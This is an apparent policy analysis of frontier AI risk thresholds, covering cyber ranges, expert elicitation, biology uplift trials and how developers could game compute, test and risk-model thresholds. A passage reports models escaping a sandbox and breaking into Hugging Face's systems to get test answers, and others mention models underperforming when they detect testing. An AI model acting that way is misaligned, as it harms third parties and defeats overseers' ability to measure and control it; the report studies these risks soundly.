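Some rough arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Mythos Preview's newer version completed the range in 60% of attempts, but it started inside the network. Anterola and colleagues put the chance of getting into a network in the first place at 60%, which would reduce the overall success rate to 36%. Suppose defenders also have some chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. The chances in the left column are invented:

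| Chance of being stopped at each step | Success probability of the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 1% |

The same model could be a serious threat to one company and a minor one to another, but its score on an undefended range would be the same in both cases. Low success rates aren't always reassuring, because an attacker who tried a thousand companies would still break into about a dozen of them at the lowest rate in the table.

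Adding defenders to a cyber range makes its results a better guide to real-world harm only if they resemble real defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) used AI models as defenders in two scenarios and found that their effect depended on the scenario and on how well they acted. A threshold that required success against "active defenders" would therefore need to specify the defenders as carefully as the token budget. The study also left open whether prompting alone can make an AI attacker hide its tracks as a skilled human would.

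### What recorded attacks confirm

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is the clearest case of attackers deliberately using AI for most of an operation. According to Jackson and colleagues, the targets included government agencies and technology companies, and the AI found security flaws, moved through networks and extracted data with little human oversight. This confirms that a model can link the stages of an attack on real networks, the ability that cyber ranges are supposed to test.

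It also shows that a model can contribute to serious harm before it can complete a whole range. But nobody knows how far the campaign would have got without the work the spies did themselves. The 80–90% figure for the AI's share of the work isn't a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with a range score.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models escaped from an environment without direct internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

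These models had to find their own way into the systems of a working company with a security team. OpenAI concluded that the abilities AISI had measured on its ranges "do apply in real-world settings". But Hugging Face's staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion, and had begun containing it before OpenAI got in touch. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) described the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

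Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the models' ability to break into Hugging Face was no surprise. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over its simulated corporate network, and Irregular had seen the model discover unknown flaws in real products. Those results support the use of task tests. However, Epoch AI made this argument the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand, and one break-in is not enough to calculate a success rate.

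The incident fits risk models less well. SaferAI's formula starts with the number of attackers, and here there were none. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks, and says the research model, which was only in internal use, was mainly responsible. One day before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anterola and colleagues had put the added harm from internal use at less than $10 million a year. The damage may well have been below that, so the incident doesn't refute their estimate, but the estimate covers only misuse by people and leaves out events like this one.

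The third piece of evidence is the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, November 2026) reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these probably involved AI.

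This pattern fits the risk models better than the range tests. Anterola and colleagues expected most of the added harm to come from large numbers of fairly simple attacks, and the UK agency's description is similar. Their estimates of 10–20% more attempts for the most common types of attack may be too low, since reported breaches in Japan rose roughly eightfold. But reported breaches aren't attempts, one country's figures may not be typical, and neither source gives the cost of the damage.

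The rise may also have involved models that would fail the full range. In July, Epoch AI cited estimates that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, had cyber abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, neither of which had completed The Last Ones. If attackers were using models of about that level in the autumn, a threshold at full completion would have missed those models. However, newer open models may have been more capable.

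Epoch AI thinks the models with the highest scores had probably done more good than harm by July. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' most advanced cyber abilities, and defenders used those abilities to find and fix flaws. A model with a lower score can therefore do more harm than one with a higher score if more attackers can use it.

### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI has tried to connect test scores to harm. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how a model's ability to solve five hacking puzzles from Cybench would affect one step of a real attack. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve each puzzle.

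In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large company's systems and has to create and install working malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of doing this without AI at 25%. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder.

Of the 20 experts invited to join the panel, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Experts made an estimate, discussed it in one of two groups, and revised it.

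The average estimates were that the models of early 2025 would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. The best models now come close to solving all of Cybench, so the higher estimate roughly applies to existing models, but nobody has checked whether it is right.

The two groups gave different estimates, which the averages don't show. For the second-easiest puzzle, the final answers ranged from 35% to 45% in Group A but only from 27% to 28% in Group B. Across all the raw answers, Group A expected the model to add about 16.5 percentage points to the baseline, while Group B expected about 2.7. If a company had set its limit at 10 points, the model would have exceeded it by Group A's estimate but stayed well below it by Group B's.

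Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development involves many messy, connected problems that the puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. Experts heard the arguments within their own group but not the other group's, so the panel arguably gave something closer to two opinions than seven. Adding more experts would give a better average, but it wouldn't resolve whether solving puzzles is good evidence of being able to write malware.

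Puzzle difficulty was also an unreliable guide to danger. One expert lowered their estimate from 45% to 40% for a puzzle that had taken human teams almost three times as long as the previous one, because it seemed more tedious than creative. Others felt some pressure to raise their estimates with each puzzle, since the puzzles got harder. Some wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once.

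In SaferAI's later study of nine attack scenarios, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had to simplify further. To use a published Cybench score, they assume that a model that scores 48% can solve the easiest 48% of the puzzles. Two models with the same score therefore get the same risk estimate, even if only one of them solved the puzzles most relevant to an attack.

### Asking about the outcome directly

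Some critics think SaferAI is asking the wrong question. Experts could examine a particular model and use everything known about it to estimate the yearly damage, instead of estimating dozens of separate quantities from two benchmarks. Benchmark scores may reveal little about the effects of a model as capable as Mythos Preview, and an expert who has seen the model at work can consider other evidence.

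Multiplying separate estimates can also miss how the quantities affect one another. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and AI raises their success rate from 10% to 20%. If nothing else changes, successful attacks double from 100 to 200. If the higher success rate makes crime more profitable and attempts double too, there will be 400. If defenders then improve enough to push the success rate back to 10%, there will be 200 again. Experts who estimate the total can allow for these reactions, but SaferAI's models treat the quantities as independent and hold defenses constant.

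SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. When asked about total damage, they may imagine different attackers and defenses without realizing it, and so estimate different things. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps a company choose safeguards, and it lets outsiders challenge each assumption. Some older research on expert judgment supports breaking questions down, although it didn't test models like these.

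Critics reply that agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they probably disagree about how to combine the steps, and SaferAI builds one way of combining them into its model. SaferAI concedes that combining the answers may cancel out the benefit of asking narrower questions. It hasn't compared its method with direct estimates of the total or validated its models against real incidents. It plans to add evidence such as range results and incident records, and would like to check its totals against direct estimates.

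The critics seem right that two benchmarks are too little evidence to estimate total harm in dollars, but direct estimates can also be badly wrong. GovAI's panel on computer worms, for instance, seems to have underestimated how quickly AI would advance. A direct estimate may be more accurate for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a company needs some explanation of how the harm happens to choose a safeguard that would bring the model back below the threshold.

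### Why biology has no usable number

In cybersecurity, evaluators can compare their estimates of the number of attempts, the probability of success and the harm per success with records of real attacks. In biology, Anterola and colleagues find that evaluators can observe none of the three. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, nobody has measured the success rate of a complete one, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but no one can check the estimates against past attacks.

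There is also no complete test like a cyber range. Many written tests are now too easy to distinguish between the best models. Human trials are more realistic, but each covers only part of the problem. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no published exercise covers the whole process, estimates each stage separately, compares results with an explicit baseline and is accepted across companies.

The need for physical work limits how much information can raise the chance of causing harm. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, so perfecting a planning stage that already succeeds half the time would only double it, and it could still be very low. This is only partly reassuring, because some stages can be done in more than one way, and Anterola and colleagues think that automation and better design tools are weakening the physical barriers.

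A biological threshold might apply when experts' estimates for each stage, combined in a simulation, showed that a model had doubled the overall probability of success, with most of the increase coming from the stages that are now hardest. This threshold is not proposed for use now, and the estimates it would require don't exist yet.

### What the human trials found

An early trial by RAND, a research organization, found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Some teams planned an attack with the internet alone, while others also had a model. The difference in the viability of their plans was not statistically significant. Walsh (2024) warned against treating this result as conclusive because of the study's limitations. The trial had only 15 small groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it tested are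 now several generations old.

Anthropic later ran its own trials. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic. In a later series, experts with PhDs wrote detailed laboratory plans with or without a model. Anterola and colleagues report that plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group's, and those written with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important warning sign.

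Neither ratio came with a confidence interval. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives average scores of 0.668 with that model and 0.498 with Claude Opus 4. Dividing those scores by the ratios gives control-group averages of about 0.339 and 0.274. If the control group for Opus 4.5 had averaged 0.334 instead of 0.339, the ratio would have reached the warning level of 2. To illustrate the uncertainty with invented figures, if each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7, well below and well above the warning level.

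The rise from 1.82 to 1.97 is therefore weak evidence that the newer model was more helpful. The conditions of the two trials also differed. Anterola and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 later appeared slightly less helpful than its predecessor. That drop could also be due to chance, or to the model detecting that it was being tested and performing below its ability.

Even a precise ratio of test scores wouldn't measure the ratio of risks. Anthropic expected a single critical failure to make a plan unworkable, and plans written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 critical failures out of a possible 18, down from 8.36 with Claude Opus 4. If every failure were equally likely and independent of the others, the share of plans with no critical failures would rise about 70-fold, from 0.001% to 0.09%, while the average score rose by only a third. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans,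 so these percentages aren't estimates, but they illustrate how a moderate rise in scores could mean a large relative increase in risk, a tiny absolute one, or both. Anthropic says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the world.

A later independent trial tested laboratory work instead of written plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants attempted five tasks over eight weeks without human guidance. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

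This result is the best evidence so far that a model can score high on biology tests without making novices competent in a laboratory. The models outperformed experts on some of those tests. They may still have helped the novices, because the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. With completion rates this low, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably, about four times as many as took part.

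The result also applies only to models from mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based work. Ten participants came from outside science, and 47 had scientific backgrounds and programming experience. Such a study is easier to repeat with newer models, but it can't show whether someone would succeed at the physical work.

### What would settle the dispute

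Better incident data would help most in cybersecurity. Anterola and colleagues expect the reporting required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 to improve their estimates. To link scores to harm, the reports would need to cover failed attempts as well as successes, and record which model the attackers used, what access they had and how much of the work they did themselves. Developers can see some of this when attackers use their services, but not when attackers run downloaded models on their own computers, so in those cases the information would have to come from victims and investigators.

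Forecasters could also make repeated predictions that others can score. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), experts warned in July that open-source models were only months away from being able to replicate the attack. Autumn reports of attackers using open models suggest the experts may have been right, but their warning gave no date or test, so nobody can say whether it has come true. A better forecast would give the probability that an open model will complete a named cyber range by a set date. SaferAI and its critics could each predict the same quantities, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported next quarter, and compare their errors over several years.

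Scoring forecasts works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose one group puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. The evidence would favor the lower estimate by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without a catastrophe. In biology, forecasters would instead have to predict more frequent events, such as the results of the next laboratory trial.

Those trials need to be larger and run by people other than the developer. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges Anthropic to expand its human trials, develop new tests with outside groups and commission independent risk assessments. If evaluators ran several trials with the same safe tasks and published the error bars, they could see whether models that score higher on written tests also help people more in the laboratory.

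## How each kind of threshold can be gamed

A test score that tracks real harm is still a poor basis for a threshold if a developer can game it by lowering the score without making the model less dangerous. Keeping a dangerous model off the market or adding safeguards that stop attackers isn't gaming, because both reduce the danger.

Some gaming is deliberate. A developer might record less compute than it used, or train a model to fail a known test. But more gaming probably comes from honest choices that happen to favor the developer. An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide when to stop testing, and a risk analyst has to estimate something nobody has measured. If each choice has several defensible answers, slight preferences for the convenient ones can add up.

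The law mostly addresses deliberate gaming. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation in California. These penalties might deter a developer from falsifying its compute records, but they probably wouldn't affect one that chose the more favorable of two reasonable test settings, especially since both states let developers define their own capability thresholds.

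### Distillation and undercounting

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student may fall below a compute threshold that the teacher exceeds, although developers usually distill models because small ones are faster and cheaper to run. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Meta also used distillation for its smaller Llama 4 models.

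A student model depends on the compute used to train its teacher model, to generate the teacher's outputs and to train the student itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, but they explain how the Commission will apply the AI Act. They leave out the compute used to train the teacher but count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the developer throws away. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

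Suppose a teacher has one trillion parameters and its developer trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The student has 30 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens, two trillion of which the teacher wrote. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the compute is:

| Source of compute | FLOP | Counts toward the student's total in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10^26 | No |
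| Generating the teacher's outputs | 4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the student | 3.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Student's total | 7.6 × 10^24 | |

The student stays below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the whole process used about twenty times that much. Counting the teacher's outputs toward the student's total limits this somewhat. If the teacher had generated four trillion tokens, the student's total would be about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

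New York and California both set their threshold at 10^26 operations. New York counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a similar rule for California. Neither definition mentions teacher models or synthetic data. New York's original law, signed in December 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but lawmakers removed this clause in March 2026, according to Cooley.

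A large company that trained both models in the example would still have to publish a safety framework because of the teacher. But when it released the student, it would not have to publish the report that New York requires for a new frontier model. A company that trained a student on the outputs of someone else's model might not fall under the law.

Developers can also leave out other stages of training. The European Commission doesn't require them to count the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, or to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. On a literal reading, a developer could exclude the compute used to generate a synthetic data set by publishing the data, though its competitors would then get it too. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4,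 which it considers a fairly extreme case.

The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30% if the developer documents its assumptions. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25.

A developer can also leave the last part of the training to another company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reasoning training behind o1 probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's training compute, so a company could make an improvement of that size without reaching the limit. Developers can also shift compute from training to running the model, where it doesn't count toward the training total.

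Supporters of compute thresholds reply that a very large training run is hard to hide. Transformer argues that few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it when they had a good chance of getting caught. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, adds that a regulator can verify training compute after the run.

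How well a regulator could do this depends on how reliable the records are. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that basic company logs would not be reliable enough to verify an AI slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Their proposal covers how a company divides its compute among many uses, which is arguably harder to check than the size of one huge run.

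The reply is convincing for secret training runs but doesn't address distillation or uncounted stages, which a developer can use openly while following the counting rules. The EU partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A developer above the threshold can ask for an exemption on the grounds that its model is less capable than those models. Both decisions depend on evidence about the model's abilities, so a developer that wants to avoid the extra obligations has a reason to prefer tests on which its model does badly.

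### How a test can produce a zero

Suppose a model completes a simulated attack in 20% of attempts when it has a large token budget and good tools. The table shows how several choices could combine to hide this capability. The success rates are invented.

| Test | Success rate per attempt | Chance of no successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attempts with a large budget and good tools | 20% | 11% |
| Ten attempts with a small budget | 10% | 35% |
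| Ten attempts with a small budget and weak tools | 5% | 60% |
| Five attempts with a small budget and weak tools | 5% | 77% |
| Five attempts with the same settings and an awkward final step | 2.5% | 88% |

The awkward final step might require the model to submit its answer in a format that it gets wrong half the time. Every choice in the table could have an innocent reason. A smaller token budget saves money, although models generally get further through AISI's simulated network with a larger one. Simple tools make models easier to compare, and a strict format makes the test easier to score. Together, these choices reduce the chance of detecting the ability from 89% to 12%, even though the model is the same in every row.

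Results on CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, show how much the test settings can matter. Anterola and colleagues report a top score of about 20% on the full set of 1,507 tasks, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset of the tasks using OpenAI's own harness. The tasks and the harness both differed, so it isn't clear which caused the gap. OpenAI's choices produced the higher score, so this isn't evidence of gaming. But a threshold of "50% on CyberGym" could give opposite results unless it specified both the tasks and the harness.

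Models may also perform worse when they recognize that they are being tested.

The simplest remedy is to fix the settings in advance, as Anterola and colleagues propose for AISI's simulated network. But fixed settings can still be too weak, so someone other than the developer should choose them and revise them as models improve.

Outside testers can do this, and they have less reason to want a low score, but they need access to the model and enough computing power to test it properly. New York's original law required a yearly independent audit, which could have checked whether developers followed their own testing procedures. Cooley notes that the amended law drops this requirement, and California never required an audit. Outside testers may therefore depend on the developer's goodwill, which gives them a reason not to demand too much.

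Evaluators could also test a copy of the model trained to do its best. They would remove the copy's tendency to refuse dangerous requests and reward it for succeeding at tasks similar to the test. If it still failed, that would be better evidence that the model lacked the ability, because the extra training should also counteract underperformance. The copy should not practice on the test itself, or it might memorize the solution. The method is expensive, and too little training would still leave some abilities hidden. It is most clearly worthwhile for models with downloadable weights, since attackers could do the same training.

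### Choosing the inputs to a risk model

An estimate of expected harm gives even more choices to the developer, who selects the scenarios, the experts, the baseline and the assumed strength of its own safeguards. Any scenario the developer leaves out adds nothing to the total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so many omissions are probably innocent.

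The choice of experts can matter just as much. In SaferAI's Cybench workshop, one group expected the model to help attackers about six times as much as the other group did. A developer could get a low estimate without pressuring anyone, by inviting more people who shared the lower group's doubts.

The assumed strength of safeguards is perhaps the easiest input to get wrong, because hardly anyone has measured it. For each type of attacker, Anterola and colleagues calculate exposure as:

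exposure = access × ability left by safeguards × speed of use × chance of escaping detection + leakage

The table shows how their figures for vetted access reduce the estimated harm from Mythos Preview:

| Type of attack | Added harm a year with public access | Exposure with vetted access | Added harm a year with vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | $26.4 billion | 0.001 | $0.03 billion |
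| Email fraud and ransomware against small companies | $23.25 billion | 0.005 | $0.12 billion |
| Attacks on large companies | $18 billion | 0.009 | $0.16 billion |
| More advanced attacks | $0.25 billion | 0.045–0.09 | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $67.9 billion | | $0.32 billion |

With these figures, vetted access stays below the $1 billion reference level. But if stolen accounts and resold access let through an extra 1.1% of the exposure from public access for every type of attacker, the total rises by about $0.75 billion to about $1.07 billion. Vetted access then exceeds the reference level, even though the model and its test results haven't changed. The UK's cyber agency has already seen attackers use illicitly resold access, so some leakage is realistic, but nobody has published a figure for how much a vetting program would allow.

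A developer could also reach the wrong verdict by being slightly optimistic about each safeguard. If each of the four multiplied factors were actually a third higher than the developer assumed, their product would be about 3.2 times as high. That alone would bring the total for vetted access to roughly $1 billion, provided leakage was negligible.

To check the exposure figures, an auditor would need to know how often identity checks accept false customers, how often users get around the model's refusals, and how often criminals take over legitimate accounts. Anterola and colleagues warn that public data may not exist for every figure. Until such data exist, a developer could at least publish the values at which its verdict would change, so outsiders could see how much the verdict depends on these figures.

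### Moving baselines

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by comparing it with a recent model. Suppose attackers succeed 10% of the time without AI, and a company accepts any model that raises that rate by no more than five percentage points over its predecessor. If each new model adds four points, attackers succeed 30% of the time after five models, but no model has crossed the threshold. If the company had compared every model with the original 10%, the second would have crossed the threshold, at 18%.

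Amazon's cyber threshold, as quoted by Jackson and colleagues, concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". This baseline can move if competitors release capable models, and each release could make Amazon's next model seem less dangerous by comparison. Amazon could reasonably argue that keeping one more model from attackers may prevent little harm if they can already get the same help elsewhere. But every company can make the same argument about the others, and the total risk can keep rising while each stays below its own threshold.

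OpenAI's biological threshold avoids the problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But almost any capable model may eventually exceed such an old baseline, and the comparison would then be little help in judging how much danger a new model adds. A company could compare its models with both the 2021 tools and recent ones, using the first comparison to track total risk and the second to estimate the effect of the next release.

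New York's law takes a middle position. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information the public can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model provides similar information. It is less clear how this exclusion applies to a web page that someone wrote with a model's help.

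Thresholds on the speed of progress have a similar weakness, because the result depends on which period counts as normal. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 152 on the capability index that Anthropic used, and Mythos Preview scored 161 two months later. Anterola and colleagues calculate that this gain was 3.3 times as fast as the earlier trend. It was only about 1.5 times as fast as the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Two models are too few for a trend, but the comparison shows how including recent models in the baseline can make acceleration look normal.

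The developer may also choose the index. Anthropic's index uses different benchmarks than Epoch AI's does, so the scores aren't directly comparable. A company that was slow to add harder benchmarks could record slower progress without intending to mislead anyone.

A company can also avoid crossing the threshold by delaying a release. If Mythos Preview had scored 176 instead of 161, its rate of progress since Claude Opus 4.5 would have been about 5.2 times the trend, enough to cross the fivefold threshold. If Anthropic had waited another 30 days to release it, the rate would have fallen to about 4.2 times, and Anthropic's staff could have used the model for research in the meantime. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, and they suggest outside audits if companies delay releases to avoid the threshold.

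### Ratings of a task's demands

No major developer uses a threshold based on cognitive demands, so there is no record of anyone gaming one. But a developer that wanted to keep its model below such a threshold could overstate how hard the dangerous task was. On the curve from the earlier invented example, raising the task's rating from level 4 to level 5 lowers the predicted chance of success for a model with an ability of 4 from 50% to 27%.

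Ratings can be off by a level, so a developer that tried several rating models could probably find one that gave a higher rating. A task may also seem more demanding if its description is a long account of everything that might go wrong rather than a short summary. The choice of test questions should matter less, except at level 5, which has so few good questions that a handful of badly written ones could lower the estimate for a strong model.

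A regulator could prevent much of this by choosing the rating model and having specialists rate the dangerous task before anyone sees the developer's results.

The table compares what a developer could change under each kind of threshold with the checks that exist so far.

| Threshold | What can move | Who controls it | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Use of distillation, stages left out of the count, effort moved to running time | The developer, within the legal counting rules | Documented estimates and the Commission's power to designate models in the EU; penalties for false statements in California |
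| End-to-end tasks | Token budget, tools, number of attempts, final step | Usually the developer; AISI for its own tests | Outside testing, mostly with the developer's cooperation |
| Expected harm | Scenarios, experts, baseline, assumed strength of safeguards | Whoever builds the risk model, often the developer | Outsiders can recalculate published estimates, but there is no routine audit of safeguards |
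| Cognitive demands | Task description, rating model, test questions, rule for combining scales | Whoever applies the method | Public rubrics and some human ratings, but none for dangerous tasks |
| Speed of AI progress | Index, trend period, release dates | Mostly the developer | Epoch AI's public index and METR's assessment of Anthropic |

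## Whether the alternatives avoid comparison with humans

Training compute is the only alternative that makes no reference to people, since anyone can count arithmetic operations without knowing what people can do. But a compute threshold may only postpone the comparison, because it selects models for capability tests, and the developer may judge the results by asking whether the model would help a novice.

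That isn't necessarily a fault, because a human standard can have three different roles:

- As the unit of a threshold, it determines where the line is. If a model crosses the threshold by matching a professional, evaluators have to decide what a professional can do.
- As an input to an estimate, it helps evaluators calculate something else, such as how many attacks amateurs will attempt.
- As an aid to explanation, it helps readers understand a result.

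One way to identify the role a reference to people plays in a threshold is to remove it and check whether the threshold can still be applied. If the reference only helps explain the threshold, the verdict on a model stays the same. If it is an input, the calculation lacks a number, which evaluators might be able to estimate in another way. If it is the unit of measurement, the threshold becomes undefined. Complaints about vague words like "novice" therefore matter most when the novice is the unit.

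### Attackers and targets

Estimates of expected harm depend on assumptions about attackers, so they still refer to novices and experts. Anterola and colleagues sort attackers into five tiers, from low-skill criminals who attack in large numbers to nation states. They adapted the tiers from a RAND classification of groups that might steal an AI company's model weights, changing the assumed resources and abilities to suit attacks on other victims. The boundaries between the tiers are probably no clearer than the meaning of "basic technical background".

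Unclear boundaries between skill groups matter less in an estimate of expected successes than in a threshold based on one group. Suppose 900 low-skill attackers each have a 5% chance of success with a model's help, and 100 skilled attackers each have a 30% chance. The expected number of successes is 75. If an analyst moves 50 people from the first group to the second, the total rises about 17%, to 87.5. That could push the estimate over a limit it was already close to, but the analyst can report both totals. If the model helped only those 50 people, whether it crossed a threshold for helping novices would depend entirely on which group they were placed in.

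Several companies specify the attacker's skill level in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues quote Amazon's cyber threshold, which refers to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. Magic, another AI developer, is more specific. One of its conditions is that a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of compute, has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could recruit such students for a trial on a simulated system, but Magic would still have to specify how large a chance counts as substantial.

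Tests of complete tasks still need a target, even though they don't need a human attacker for comparison. OpenAI's word "hardened" arguably implies a human standard, because a hardened system is roughly one that skilled people struggle to break into. Evaluators can avoid this by listing the protections the target must have, as Meta's original framework did for corporate networks by specifying full patching and multi-factor login.

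Elsewhere, Meta's framework defined capabilities by comparison with human experts. One scenario concerned software flaws that would take "human expert teams one month or more, on average, to find". If a model found a flaw in an hour, an evaluator would have to guess how long experts would have needed, or pay several teams to search for it without telling them the answer. Another part described the relevant ability as solving complex hacking puzzles "at the level of a professional cyber expert", though Meta could have named a set of puzzles instead.

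AISI's estimate that a person would need about 20 hours for its simulated attack is much less of a problem, because it only helps explain the result. A model would complete the same number of steps if the true figure were 40 hours.

### How the ADeLe rubrics define their levels

A third of the ADeLe demand scales define their levels by reference to people, although the scales rate tasks and so seem to avoid human comparison. The table sorts all 18 scales by how Zhou and colleagues' rubrics word the levels.

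| Scales | Basis of the levels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, social, formal and applied sciences (4 scales) | The stage of schooling at which people typically learn the material | Level 4 is undergraduate knowledge |
| Everyday knowledge (1) | Who in a society has the knowledge | Level 2 is what most adults know |
| Volume (1) | The time a fully competent person would need | Level 4 is 100 to 1,000 minutes |
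| General abilities (11) | Mostly features of the task | Level 3 for attention involves several distractors or a fairly large area to search |
| Atypicality (1) | How often the task appears online, in textbooks or in tests | At level 0, the same question appears many times |

The general ability scales avoid comparison with humans, with a few exceptions. The top level for quantitative reasoning requires reasoning "at the expert level", and the scale for knowing the limits of one's knowledge depends partly on who is answering. One of its examples asks the respondent to say something that shows their level of Estonian, and assumes they know a little.

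A threshold based on the science scales could reintroduce the comparison with an undergraduate from Anthropic's lower biological tier, since a dangerous task might be rated 4 for applied science. The comparison is less of a problem here because the rating describes the material. A rater has to decide whether a task needs something like molecular orbital theory, one of the level 4 examples for natural science, and doesn't have to imagine what a typical graduate could do with a model's help.

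School stages are still a loose guide. The rubric for formal sciences gives the properties of basic shapes as an example of both elementary school knowledge (level 1) and high school knowledge (level 3), so two raters could reasonably put the same question two levels apart. More precise examples would fix this without removing the reference to schooling.

The top level of the volume scale covers any task that would take a person about 16 hours or more, so AISI's simulated attack and a year-long weapons project would get the same rating.

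Human populations also affect the spacing of the levels. Zhou and colleagues' rule of thumb was that about a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the one below. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, checked this against results from school assessments and other tests. Most of those tests covered particular groups, such as 15-year-olds, so the researchers asked language models to estimate how the whole world's population would do. They then calculated how steeply success fell from one level to the next:

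| Scale | Fall in the number of people who succeed, per level | Fall over two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 10 times | 100 times |
| Volume | about 32 times | about 1,000 times |
| Attention | about 17 times | about 290 times |
| Knowledge | about 5 times | about 26 times |
| Comprehension and expression | almost none | almost none |

A model that falls two levels short on attention may therefore be much further from success, by human standards, than one that falls two levels short on knowledge. A regulator who averages the scales would treat these two shortfalls as equal. Comparing the model with the task on each scale separately largely avoids this problem, because spreading out the levels of a scale wouldn't change whether the model is above or below the task's demand.

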